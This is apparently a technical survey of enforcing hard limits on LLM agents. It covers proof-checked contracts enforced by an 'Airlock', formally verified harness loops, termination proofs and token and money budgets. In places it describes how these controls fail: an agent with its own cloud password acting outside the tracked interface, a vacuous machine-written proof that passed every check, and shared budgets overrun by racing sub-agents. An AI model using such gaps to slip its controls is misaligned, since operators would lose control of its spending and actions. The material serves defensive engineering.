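The world can also change while the agent is thinking, so the Airlock keeps running a control routine between calls. This routine waits, corrects the situation or closes the contract. A request specifies how many rounds of the routine may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover every change that could happen in that time.

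### Keeping enough money for the shutdown

Some costs build up while the agent does nothing. For example, a cloud provider charges by the minute for running jobs, which may take a while to stop. A filter that only checks the agent's actions can't keep such a bill within a limit.

Ciliberto and colleagues give a contract for this case, with a budget B and a deadline d. Its state contains the bill b so far, an upper limit r on the combined charging rate of the running jobs, the time t, and a shutdown allowance h. Stopping the jobs takes at most δ units of time. The allowance equals δ while the jobs run normally, counts down during a shutdown, and is zero, like r, once no jobs remain. The condition is

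b + r·h ≤ B, and, while the contract is ongoing, t + h ≤ d.

The jobs can charge at most r·h more before they stop. Requiring only b ≤ B would not be enough, because the bill could equal B while jobs are still running.

Suppose the budget is 100 dollars, the jobs cost at most 2 dollars a minute, stopping them takes at most 5 minutes, and the deadline is minute 60. The condition then requires a bill of at most 90 dollars while the jobs run normally. The control routine checks the bill every minute. It may wait for another period p only if b + r(p + h) ≤ B and t + p + h ≤ d, which here means b + 12 ≤ 100 and t + 6 ≤ 60. If the jobs start at minute 0 and charge the full rate, the last minutes look like this:

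| Minute | Bill | Calculation | Control routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | $88 | 88 + 12 = 100 | Waits |
| 45 | $90 | 90 + 12 = 102 | Starts to stop the jobs |
| 48 | $96 | 96 + 2 × 2 = 100 | Shutdown continues |
| 50 | $100 | No further charges | All jobs have stopped |

During the shutdown, the bill rises by at most 2 dollars a minute and the reserve for the remaining minutes shrinks by at least as much, so their sum never exceeds 100 dollars. The contract stays open after minute 50 because only the money was short. If the time test had failed, the control routine would also have closed the contract.

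A request for more jobs must preserve the same condition. Suppose the bill is 40 dollars and the agent wants to raise the combined rate to 10 dollars a minute, with a launch that takes at most half a minute. The bill could reach 45 dollars during the launch, and the shutdown reserve would be 50, so the agent can prove that the total stays within 100. If the bill were 60 dollars, it could not, because 60 + 50 is already 110. Even an allowed launch may be useless. If the bill does reach 45 dollars, letting the jobs run for another minute before shutdown could bring the total to 45 + 10 × 6 = 105 dollars, so the control routine stops them immediately. The contract guarantees only that the agent stays within budget, so the agent has to plan launches that leave its jobs enough time to run.

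### The theorems and their assumptions

The main theorem of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* guarantees that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is again by invariant, since the contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and every accepted call and every round of the control routine preserves C. A second theorem shows that a contract of the standard type has exactly one of three outcomes: it never starts, it is settled after the agent has proved that the goal holds, or the control routine terminates it.

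Another theorem extends the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the real world, and to every agent, including a malicious one. It also ensures that a contract with a deadline begins to settle or terminate by that deadline. None of the theorems guarantees that the agent completes its task.

A public repository contains the formal definitions and proofs that Lean has checked. The paper itself leaves it to the repository to list which of its results they cover. Machine-checked proofs remove doubts about the mathematics, but the theorems also have assumptions about the deployed system:

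- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs as specified.
- Every tool model covers everything that can happen during a call.
- The control routine can preserve C from any state that satisfies it.
- The records describe the world correctly, and C is strong enough to give the protection that the parties want.
- The agent can act only through the Airlock.

Each of these can fail in the cloud example. If the provider takes 8 minutes to stop the jobs instead of 5, the bill can reach 90 + 16 = 106 dollars. If it also charges for stored data after the jobs have stopped, the bill keeps rising even though the recorded rate is zero. And if the agent has its own password for the cloud account, it can start jobs that the Airlock doesn't track.

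To prevent the last of these, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox that has no network connection, except possibly to the company that hosts its model. The Airlock keeps all passwords. This isolation also saves work, because the analysis of a tool then holds for any agent. Without it, the tool models would have to include everything an agent might do directly. If that included breaking the contract, no call could be proved safe.

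### Writing the right contract

Even perfect enforcement can't make up for a requirement missing from the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Every call could pass the check, and the trip would still be useless. They propose AI assistants that draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that are allowed but unwanted. Parties could also reuse templates that others have reviewed.

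The paper reports no experiments testing these proposals, but it lists what a trial would need to measure: whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find the proofs in time, and how many resources a completed task uses in total.

The objection is weaker for limits on spending than for most contracts. "The bill never exceeds 100 dollars" is short and hard to misread, and most of the difficulty is in the tool models. Limits on errors are harder, because someone has to define an error. When no formula can define one, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. In the paper's travel contract, the agent may book only hotels that the expert has rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock records each rating, so asking again doesn't help the agent. The guarantee then covers the ratings rather than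 the quality of the hotels, and a hotel may have written its description to get a high rating.

### A table or a proof for each action

| | Precomputed table | Proof for each action |
|---|---|---|
| States | A finite list | Anything the contract's formal language can describe |
| Work in advance | Model the environment and compute the levels | Write the contract and the tool models |
| Work for each action | One comparison | Find a proof and check it |
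| When a safe action is refused | If the model overstates a cost or risk | Also if the agent finds no proof in time |
| Experiments | Models with up to 160,000 states | None so far |

For a plain budget with known worst-case resource use, both methods can allow exactly the same actions, and the table is simpler. Proofs become useful when the states are too varied to list, or when the condition is so complex that no algorithm can decide it in every case.

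Proofs can also allow more than simple fixed rules do. A rule that caps each of three hotel nights at 600 euros would keep spending within the travel budget of 2,000, but it would refuse one night at 900 followed by two at 500, which cost only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their statement is the weakest one that works, meaning that any safe rule that uses the same information and models allows only calls for which the statement is true.

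An advantage of the table is that the algorithm finds the necessary reserve by itself, whereas whoever writes a contract has to include it in C. In the 20-unit example, "total spending is at most 20" would be a poor choice, because an agent with one unit left satisfies it but no longer has the 3 units needed to finish. The right condition is that the agent's remaining resource never falls below the least safe level of its current state.

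This suggests using both methods together where a finite model is good enough. A computer works out the lowest safe levels, the contract uses them as its condition, and someone proves once that the resulting filter is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that such a proof covers every call the filter allows, so the agent no longer has to search for a proof for each call.

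## Proving that the loop around a language model stops

A filter on actions limits an agent only if the harness runs the filter before every action. The harness is ordinary software and usually short, so existing tools can verify it even though they can't verify the model. For example, they can prove that the loop takes at most 40 steps whatever the model returns.

### Letting the model return anything

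Program verifiers have a standard way, called havoc, to represent an unconstrained model. Moon and Varshney use it in Dafny, a programming language whose checker proves that a program meets its stated conditions before it runs. They declare the model as a procedure with a return type but no body. This declaration gives the checker only the type of the result, so the checker accepts a proof only if it holds for every value of that type.

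For the refund agent, the type could have five values: look up an order, read the policy, issue a refund, hand the case to a human, and finish. A harness with a limit of 40 steps then looks like this:

```
k := 0
while k < 40:
    a := any action of the permitted type
    k := k + 1
    if a is "finish": stop
    if a is allowed: run a
```

The counter k never exceeds 40, because it starts at 0 and the line that adds 1 runs only when k is at most 39. Each pass makes at most one tool call, so the agent makes at most 40. This argument doesn't depend on the value of a, so the limit holds for any model.

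The proof's usefulness depends on the list of actions. If one action is "run this shell command", the agent still runs at most 40 commands, but a single command can send a thousand network requests. Moon and Varshney therefore want framework designers to offer a short list of narrow actions.

A real model returns text, which a parser has to turn into an action. The proof assumes that the parser and a small connecting module deliver only values of the permitted type.

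### From a short specification to the running harness

A real harness has much more state than one counter, so direct proofs about it are long and hard to read. Moon and Varshney instead prove the rules for a short abstract model of the harness, then show that the detailed program never does anything the abstract model couldn't do. Computer scientists call this relationship refinement.

Whenever the harness affects the outside world, for instance by reading a file or calling a tool, it produces an event. Refusing an action produces an event with no effect. The proof defines which program states match which abstract states, and then establishes three facts:

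- The two starting states match.
- From any pair of matching states, whatever step the program takes, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, after which the states match again.
- If the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the program's step.

By induction, every run of the program has a matching abstract run with the same actions in the same order. The abstract model obeys the rules for every sequence of actions, so the program does too. For example, suppose the program stores the whole conversation and a step counter, the abstract model stores only a step counter, and two states match when their counters are equal. If some branch of the program runs a tool without counting it, that step has no abstract counterpart and Dafny rejects the proof.

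Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which developers describe an agent as a graph. They gave it an interface of four actions. Dafny proved that the agent reads only files inside its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and never exceeds the configured number of steps. Dafny also compiled the verified source into the Python program that runs. To their knowledge, nobody had previously verified an agent framework this way.

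A pipeline of Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. This takes little effort compared with writing such proofs by hand, but the trial covered only two small agents.

One of the runs proved almost nothing. The agent read documents, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents, and the pipeline left the tool-call field empty throughout. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" is true when no tool calls are recorded, so the proof passed Dafny and all three of the pipeline's quality checks without restricting which documents the agent could read. As with contracts, a human still has to check that the rule covers the right thing. For a step limit, that mainly means checking that the counter goes up when it should.

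The guarantee for the deployed agent also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the checked interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The Airlock needs the same assumption. Moon and Varshney's proof doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so they recommend also running a verified harness inside a sandbox.

### A counter that nothing resets

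The PocketFlow proof covers the limit on the number of steps but not whether the loop ends. A loop can obey such a limit without ending. If the loop above added 1 to k only when it ran an allowed action, the agent would still make at most 40 tool calls. But an unconstrained model could return a forbidden action every time, so the loop would run forever and the operator would pay for a model call on every pass.

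In the loop as written, every pass adds one to k, so the number of passes left, 40 − k, falls each time. This makes 40 − k a ranking function and limits the loop to at most 40 passes. If each pass ends, the loop ends. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove this in *Bounded Loops* for a loop in which an agent attempts a task and a separate check, the gate, accepts or rejects each attempt.

The proof takes only a few lines, but making its assumptions true takes more work. One assumption is that every call ends. A step limit doesn't ensure this, because a single call can hang forever without exceeding the limit, so each call also needs a timeout. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that platforms such as Kubernetes and Temporal, which companies use to run long jobs, have enforced timeouts for years. A timeout stops the harness from waiting, but it doesn't necessarily stop the work. For example,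 a payment service may still complete a refund after the call has timed out.

Nothing may reset the counter k, either. If the harness keeps k only in memory, a crash erases it, and an agent that resumes afterwards gets another 40 steps.

Finally, every path through the loop has to include the check. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* bases its termination proof on a final check that no setting can switch off. But in the paper's simplified code, an exception for the first round comes before that check, so the function would allow a second round even when the limit is one. The error has no effect there, because an outer loop enforces the same limit and the experiments used six rounds.

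A budget can replace the counter. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions with a budget of B₁ tool calls and B₂ output tokens. If no pass raises either remaining budget, and every pass lowers at least one by at least a fixed amount ζ, the loop ends after at most ⌈(B₁ + B₂)/ζ⌉ passes, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof is the same countdown, applied to the sum of the remaining budgets.

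The fixed amount is necessary because an agent that spent half of its remaining money on each step would never run out. Calls and tokens are counted in whole numbers, so ζ = 1 works if every pass uses at least one call or token.

The resulting limit can be very loose. With budgets of 40 tool calls and 20,000 tokens, ζ = 1 gives a limit of 20,040 passes. If every pass either makes a tool call or writes at least 100 tokens, counting each budget separately lowers the limit to 40 + 200 = 240. A plain step counter is simpler and usually gives a lower limit.

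### A limit on steps is not a limit on calls

Many developers describe their agents in configuration files, with a line such as "maximum steps: 20". *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) translates these files into a small formal language to give them a precise meaning. The language is based on the lambda calculus, a standard theory of functions. A loop with limit n becomes the expression fixₙ. The body of the loop receives the current text and a function that continues the loop with limit n − 1. When the limit reaches zero, the expression returns the text unchanged. Liu proves that fixₙ ends after at most n steps if every model call and tool call ends.

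The written proof assumes that each step continues the loop at most once. Ordinary agent loops do this, but the language's typing rules also allow a body that continues the loop twice, such as an agent that splits its task and gives each half to a copy of itself. With n = 20, such an agent can take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps. It still ends, but n limits only how deep the delegation goes.

Liu also states a cost limit of n times the price of the most expensive single call. For 20 steps and one-cent model calls, the limit is 20 cents. The formula is wrong when one step makes several calls. If each of the 20 steps makes three one-cent calls, the run costs 60 cents.

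The proof is wrong because Liu assumes that each step makes at most one call, but describes a step as including a model call followed by a tool call. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu allows two calls per step and gets 40 cents. Liu checked much of the theory in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the paper's list of checked results doesn't include the cost limit.

The correct limit on resource use is n times the most that a whole *step* can use. If a step makes at most m calls and each uses at most c, the total is at most n × m × c. For model calls, c has to allow for the longest text the harness might send.

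Liu's tests couldn't have revealed the error, because the results fit both the wrong formula and the right one. Five agents with step limits from 4 to 20 made between 3 and 15 calls, and none made more calls than its step limit.

### When a later failure restarts earlier work

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, then uses the result to draft a refund and, separately, a letter to the customer. The harness allows 4 attempts at the lookup, 3 at the refund and 5 at the letter. If finished tasks stay finished, the agent makes at most 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 attempts. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a harness like this, with a fixed plan and limited retries. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that its termination proof depends on finished tasks staying finished.

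This rule can be too strict. The refund draft may fail three times because the lookup returned the wrong order, and a fourth attempt at the draft wouldn't help. It makes more sense to repeat the lookup and everything that depends on it. The repeated tasks need fresh attempts, so the harness restores their counters. A proof that relies on the counters never being reset then no longer applies.

One apparent solution is to give each task its own limit on restarts. Let the refund and the letter each restart the lookup once, and suppose that a restart also restores the restart limit of the *other* draft, along with its attempts. The agent can then run forever:

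| Pass | What happens | Restarts left for the refund | Restarts left for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund fails and restarts the lookup | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | The letter fails and restarts the lookup | 1 (restored) | 0 |
| 3 | The refund fails and restarts the lookup | 0 | 1 (restored) |
| 4 | The letter fails and restarts the lookup | 1 (restored) | 0 |

Each restart uses up one task's allowance and refills the other's, so the total has no limit even though each task stays within its own limits on every pass.

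Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks that restart each other directly. Their definitions rule this out, because a task may restart only tasks that it depends on, and two tasks can't depend on each other. The example with a shared lookup follows this rule. It also shows that the problem comes from refilling the allowances rather than from having separate ones. Without refills, the refund and the letter could cause at most two restarts in total.

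Bhardwaj and colleagues use a single limit R on restarts for the whole run, which nothing restores. They prove that the total number of attempts is then at most

(R + 1) × (the sum of the attempt limits).

With limits of 4, 3 and 5 and R = 2, this is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts.

A cost certificate like those for the order lookups proves it. Let

V = 12 × (restarts left) + (attempts left in the current pass).

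V starts at 12 × 2 + 12 = 36. Every attempt lowers it by 1. A restart lowers the first term by 12 and raises the second by at most 12, because the three tasks never have more than 12 attempts between them. V therefore never rises. It is also never negative, so the agent makes at most 36 attempts.

The published proof uses the pair (restarts left, attempts left) instead, and compares the number of restarts first. The pair works like a countdown timer in hours and minutes, where the minutes go back up whenever the hour drops, but the timer still reaches zero. The proof also rules out endless activity between attempts by showing that each task starts at most once per pass.

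The agent can reach 36 attempts if, on all three passes, the lookup succeeds only on its fourth attempt, the refund succeeds on its third, and the letter fails five times. For other plans, the formula overestimates the maximum. If the letter depended on the refund and could restart only the refund, each restart would add at most 3 + 5 = 8 attempts, and the maximum would be 12 + 2 × 8 = 28. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the looser formula because an operator can calculate it from the configuration file without tracing which tasks a restart affects.

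The restart count has to survive a crash, so their software computes it from a log on disk. When they removed this safeguard to see whether a test would catch the change, the test never finished. The software also refuses to run a plan that allows restarts but sets no limit on the whole run.

### Testing the limit

Bhardwaj and colleagues then checked whether their software stops exactly where the formulas for a single loop predict. They replaced the language model with a script that always behaves the same way. It repaired one faulty record per attempt, with a limit of ten attempts.

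The script received between 1 and 16 faulty records in each of nine cases, and the number of attempts matched the prediction every time. With up to ten records, it made one attempt per record and finished. With 12 or 16, it stopped after ten attempts with records still unrepaired.

A second test covered a rule that ends the loop after three consecutive attempts change nothing. The script did useful work on its first 0, 1, 2 or 4 attempts and then stalled. As predicted, the loop stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts respectively, three to seven fewer than the limit of ten. The rule can only shorten a run. If an agent changed something trivial on every attempt, such as a timestamp, the rule would never apply, but the loop would still stop after ten attempts.

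A predictable script is good for testing a counter because it gives an exact number to compare with. The results don't show how many attempts a language model would need. They also don't verify the restart formula, since each test ran a single loop without restarts.

### Step limits in agent frameworks

The August 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, which Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, lists a limit on the rounds of tool use within one request, but this doesn't limit the total over many requests. The documentation also describes an optional feature, marked as experimental, that reruns the agent until some test passes, up to a set number of times.

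In the same month, DeepSeek published a harness that gives one goal to a series of fresh agents and caps the number of rounds. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the harness's documentation leaves limits on tokens, price and time for later.

Limits at different levels multiply. If a harness allows 10 rounds and each fresh agent may take 40 steps, the total can reach 400 steps.

Liu examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub and found 483 without an explicit tool for finishing:

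| How the agent can still stop | Configurations |
|---|---|
| The framework has its own stopping logic | 300 |
| The file sets a limit such as a maximum number of iterations | 95 |
| Liu's tool found neither | 88 |

The last figure may be too high, because a limit can be in program code that the tool didn't read. In a sample of 50 problems of various types that the tool reported, 23 were harmless, either for this reason or because an environment variable supplied the missing setting.

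Only some ways of stopping guarantee a bound on every run, although Liu treats them as equivalent. AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, can stop when a message contains an agreed phrase, but an unconstrained model may never write that phrase. The same problem affects any framework that relies on the model to output a signal that it has finished, so some of the 300 agents in the largest group may have no limit at all.

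### Stopping without finishing

A proof that the loop stops doesn't show that the agent will complete its task. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a loop that used up all its attempts on every run and then halted, as their theorem requires. The agent program inside it was returning empty output, and the log didn't record this.

A harness should therefore report clearly why it stopped. In Liu's language, a loop that reaches its limit returns its current text. This has the same type as a finished answer, so the next program in a chain can't distinguish the two by type. Bhardwaj and colleagues label a task "done" only if the gate accepted the work, and "halted" if the attempts ran out first. The "done" label is only as reliable as the gate. Another label marks runs that are waiting for a human's approval. Their termination theorem excludes these runs because a step limit can't guarantee that a person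 will reply.

A fixed limit also stops the loop regardless of how good the work is so far. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* compared stopping rules on 60 questions, with one model drafting answers and another criticising them. A rule that stopped once the drafts no longer changed much in meaning used 38 percent fewer tokens than always running six rounds, and the average quality score was almost the same. Keeping the first draft used 86 percent fewer tokens and scored no worse. Always choosing the best-scoring draft would have raised the average from 0.67 to about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the last draft before the limit is often not the best one.

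## Enforcing a limit on tokens and money

The price of a model call depends on the length of its input and output, so a cap of 40 steps doesn't keep the refund agent within 2 dollars. The harness has to limit spending separately, even though each price is available only after the call.

### Checking after each call

The simplest harness adds up the prices of finished calls and starts no new call once the total reaches the cap. Ye and Tan describe a monitor of this kind and acknowledge that it can't prevent a single expensive call from pushing the total over the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

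Limiting the price of each call also limits the overshoot. Suppose the cap is B and no call costs more than c. The last call starts while the total is still below B, so the final total is below B + c. If up to k calls can run at once, all of them may start before the price of any is added to the total, so the final total is only guaranteed to be below B + kc. With a cap of 2 dollars and five parallel calls of up to 40 cents each, the agent can spend almost 4 dollars.

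Some deployed products check this way too. Anthropic lets developers cap spending on an agent session that runs on its servers. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a session with a 10-cent cap that ended at 12 cents. The cap takes effect between requests, so Avilla advises developers to leave room for one more request. If several sub-agents have requests running at once, the margin may have to cover all of them. The limits in Docker's *Budget* also stop a run when it exceeds a set amount of money, tokens or working time, but they apply only if the developer sets them.

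*Token Budgets* tested five common arrangements on an agent that keeps retrying a task. All five exceeded the money cap in all 30 runs. Three limited only the number of steps or turns, and the other two checked the price after each call.

### Reserving the worst case first

A harness can avoid the overshoot by setting aside the most that a call could cost before making it:

1. Estimate the number of input tokens, erring on the high side, and multiply by the input price.
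2. Add the price of the longest output that the request will allow.
3. Refuse the call if this sum exceeds the balance. Otherwise, deduct it. The deducted amount is the reservation.
4. Make the call, with the output limit in the request.
5. When the provider reports the real price, return the difference to the balance. This step is called settlement.

Suppose the refund agent has spent 1.50 of its 2.00 dollars, and that input costs 5 dollars per million tokens and output 25 dollars. The next call can use at most 40,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, so the harness reserves 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 dollars, and the balance falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The call actually uses 30,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, which cost 0.25 dollars. The harness returns the unused 0.15, which raises the balance to 0.25. If the following call also needs a reservation of 0.40, the harness refuses it.

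Sometimes the real price never arrives, for example because the connection breaks while the model is writing. The software for running agents described in *Agent libOS* (2026) releases the reservation if the call certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reservation. This may overstate the cost, but it prevents the agent from spending the same money twice.

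The method suits calls whose price is final when they end. Jobs that keep incurring charges after the call ends need a shutdown allowance like the one in the cloud contract.

### Two sub-agents and one balance

Reservations fail if the harness checks the balance and deducts the money in separate steps. Suppose two sub-agents share the refund agent's budget and each wants to make a call that costs the full 0.40 dollars:

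| Moment | Sub-agent 1 | Sub-agent 2 | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a balance of $0.50 | | $1.50 |
| 2 | | Reads the same $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 3 | Calls the model | Calls the model | $1.50 |
| 4 | Records $0.40 | Records $0.40 | $2.30 |

Each sub-agent checked the balance correctly, but together they exceeded the cap by 30 cents. To prevent this, the harness must check and deduct in one indivisible step. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which makes other sub-agents wait while one reserves money. The lock is needed only for the reservation and the settlement, so the model calls can still run in parallel. *Agent libOS* likewise distinguishes a preliminary check, which can reject a call but holds no money for it, from a recorded reservation.

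Microsoft found a related bug while testing TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. Two agents ran in separate processes, each with its own counter. Each counter allowed the full budget of $2, so together the agents could spend $4 while every local check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger.

In its strict mode, TokenOps reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a trip over the network. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. The default is faster, but two agents can act on outdated balances, so it doesn't guarantee that they stay under the cap.

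### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

The harness can also give each sub-agent its own share in advance. Ye and Tan require the shares to add up to no more than the parent's budget. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and surprises, and then dividing the rest in one of three ways:

- equally, if nobody knows how hard the subtasks are;
- in proportion to their estimated difficulty;
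- according to what the sub-agents ask for, with a cap on each request.

When a sub-agent finishes, the unused part of its share goes into a common pool with the reserve. For example, a parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in reserve and give its three sub-agents 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its unused 15,000 tokens increase the pool to 25,000, which the other two can draw on.

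Spending can exceed the budget even when the agents' shares add up correctly. Ye and Tan report no violations of their rule in 50 trials with a three-agent research team, but the rule applies to the shares rather than to spending. The agent that used 56,000 tokens when its share was 40,000 took part in one of these trials. Its excess of 16,000 tokens would have exceeded the entire reserve in the example by 6,000. Each sub-agent therefore still has to reserve money from its own share before each call.

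### Proving the cap

Let B be the cap, L the balance, O the sum of the reservations for calls still running, and S the sum of the prices recorded at settlement. If sub-agents have their own shares, L is the pool plus all the sub-agents' balances.

At the start, L = B and O = S = 0. A reservation of r moves r from L to O. A settlement at price a removes r from O, adds a to S and returns r − a to L. Neither step changes the sum, so L + O + S = B throughout the run. The harness refuses any reservation larger than L, so L is never negative and O + S ≤ B.

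If every running call costs at most its reservation and every finished call costs at most its recorded price, the true total is at most O + S and cannot exceed B. The order of the calls doesn't matter, so the proof also covers parallel calls if each step is indivisible.

*Token Budgets* derives the cap from five assumptions:

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| The input estimate is never too low | The provider adds text to the prompt or changes its tokenizer |
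| The provider never bills for more output than the request allows | Reasoning tokens outside the output limit |
| The price recorded at settlement is at least the real one | Missing or incorrect usage reports |
| Prices stay the same during the run | A price increase |
| Amounts fit the program's number format | Almost nothing, since the limit is 2⁶³ units |

The proof also needs every paid call to go through the harness.

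The published proof contains a minor error. It bounds the sum of all reservations by B, but this sum can exceed B when the harness returns unused money. For example, if each call reserves 0.40 dollars and costs 0.25, an agent with 2 dollars can make seven calls. Its reservations add up to 2.80 dollars, although it spends only 1.75. The conclusion about spending is still correct because it follows from O + S ≤ B.

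The input estimate is hard to guarantee because the provider, not the harness, counts the tokens. *Token Budgets* bases its estimate on the length of the request in bytes. For Anthropic's models, the unadjusted estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on prompts with nested tool descriptions, so the software doubles it. In the worst case, the doubled estimate would have exceeded the actual count by only about 6 percent. In a separate set of 243 tests, no estimate was too low, but tests can't rule out a prompt whose estimate would be.

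Incorrect usage reports do more damage because the harness can't detect them. *Token Budgets* simulated a provider that underreports, using 1,000 real pairs of reservations and prices. When the provider reported half of each price, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, by 14 percent on average. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 138 percent on average.

The balance equation also limits this damage. If the provider always reports at least a fifth of the price, the true total is at most five times the cap. Comparing the records with the provider's actual bills helps more. In the simulation where the provider reported a fifth of the price, correcting the records after every three calls reduced the average overshoot from 138 to 23 percent. An operator can remove the assumption by never returning unused money, but the agent in the example could then make only five calls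 instead of seven.

### Whether the output limit covers reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate steps that the user may not see but has to pay for. *Token Budgets* excludes these reasoning tokens from its theorem, on the grounds that the output limit doesn't cover them. It estimates that they amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. At the prices above, a call that reserves money for 8,000 output tokens costs a dollar more than planned if the provider bills for another 40,000 reasoning tokens.

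Anthropic's *Task budgets* contradicts this for Anthropic's models. As of June 2026, it describes the parameter max_tokens as a hard cap on all the tokens the model generates in one request. It recommends a value of at least 64,000 at the highest effort settings, so that the model has room to think as well as act. Reasoning therefore appears to count toward the limit. If so, the output assumption holds for these models, and a reservation based on max_tokens is large enough. But the model may use much of the limit on reasoning and leave its answer unfinished.

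The same page is less clear about whether the reported output count includes thinking tokens. A comment in its Python example says it does, while a comment in its TypeScript example says to add them separately. A developer who settles using a count that is too low would return too much money to the balance.

*Token Budgets* recommends that users of reasoning models rely mainly on the providers' own controls, such as a maximum number of thinking tokens or an effort setting. Only the maximum helps with a proof, because an effort setting changes how much the model reasons but doesn't set a number of tokens that the harness could reserve. For any other provider, the operator has to check whether the output limit includes reasoning before relying on it.

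### Budgets that a program cannot copy

The proof assumes that no part of the program spends the same money twice. The compiler for the programming language Rust can check this before the program runs, because it tracks which part of the program owns each value. When one part passes a value to another, the first part gives up ownership, and the compiler rejects any later attempt by that part to use the value.

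*Token Budgets* represents a budget as a value that the program can't copy. Three operations change who holds the money:

- "Spend" takes a budget and returns what is left, with a receipt for the settlement.
- "Split" takes a budget and returns two smaller ones that add up to it.
- "Merge" takes two budgets and returns their sum.

The compiler therefore rejects a program that copies a budget, spends it twice, or keeps using it after giving it to a sub-agent. A program may discard an unspent budget, which is harmless because the agent then spends less. Types that allow a value to be used at most once are called affine.

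In the example with two sub-agents, the parent can't let both of them hold the same 50 cents. If it splits the money into two shares of 25 cents, the cap holds, but neither sub-agent can reserve the 40 cents it needs for its call. With one locked balance, one of them could have made its call.

Ownership doesn't prove the cap by itself. The compiler knows nothing about prices, so the limit still depends on a subtraction during the run and on the five assumptions. There are other gaps as well:

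- Any code with access to the function that creates budgets can make a new one, so the software restricts this function to an approved list of files.
- Libraries may contain "unsafe" code, where Rust relaxes some of its checks, and such code could forge a budget.
- Ownership works within one process, so agents on different servers still need a shared ledger.
- The guarantee covers the source code. *Token Budgets* leaves open whether it carries over to the compiled program, and estimates that a proof would take about 12 person-months.

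### An experiment with parallel sub-agents

*Token Budgets* tested these methods with three sub-agents that called a real model at the same time. The program estimated that each call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, but each call in the main test cost 23, so three calls cost 69.

| Program | Cap | Runs over the cap | Calls allowed per run | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
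| Python, shared balance with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, shared balance with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |

The locked Rust program spent so little because its test used a much shorter prompt. With a cap of 60, each sub-agent's share of the split budget was 20 units, which was less than the estimate, so no calls took place.

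The 30 runs of each program are nearly identical because the experiment used the model's least random setting, so they show how the bug works but not how often it occurs in practice. The unlocked program would also have passed the test with a cap of 69 or more, so a developer who tests with a high cap could miss the bug until the budget is tight.

A correctly locked counter in Python protected the cap just as well as Rust's ownership rules. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter matched the Rust software. The advantage of ownership is that programmers don't have to remember the lock. When *Token Budgets* translated the faulty program into Rust in three ways, the compiler rejected all three. This check is useful in a large Rust program with many sub-agents, but it gives little reason to rewrite a Python agent whose budget code is short and easy to review.

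### The price of caution

High estimates protect the cap but set aside money that the agent doesn't need. *Token Budgets* compared three ways to estimate a call:

| Estimate | Reservation divided by real price | Extra delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes with a fixed margin | 2.5 (median), 6.2 (mean) | Negligible |
| Length in bytes with a margin that adapts to earlier calls | 2.1 (median) | Negligible |
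| Token count requested from the provider | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

For an agent that makes one call at a time, the loss is smaller than these ratios suggest. Each settlement returns the unused money, so when the harness refuses a call, the balance is less than one reservation. In the worked example, 25 cents remain. Reservations restrict parallel calls more, because they all count at once. A 2-dollar budget covers five simultaneous reservations of 40 cents each, although it could pay for eight calls at the real price of 25 cents each. If the budget is smaller than one reservation, the agent can't make any calls.

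In a trial with an existing Rust agent framework, an agent had 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The harness allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and the agent spent 4.04 cents. Without the cap, the tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents. When four sub-agents shared the same cap, they spent 4.00 cents in total. The harness served their requests in order of arrival, so one sub-agent made 11 calls and another only 2.

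A lower output limit also makes each reservation smaller. The harness can then allow more calls, but it risks cutting off a useful answer.

### Advisory limits and enforced limits

Putting a budget in the prompt does not enforce a limit, because the model can still exceed it. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded the tight token budgets they were given.

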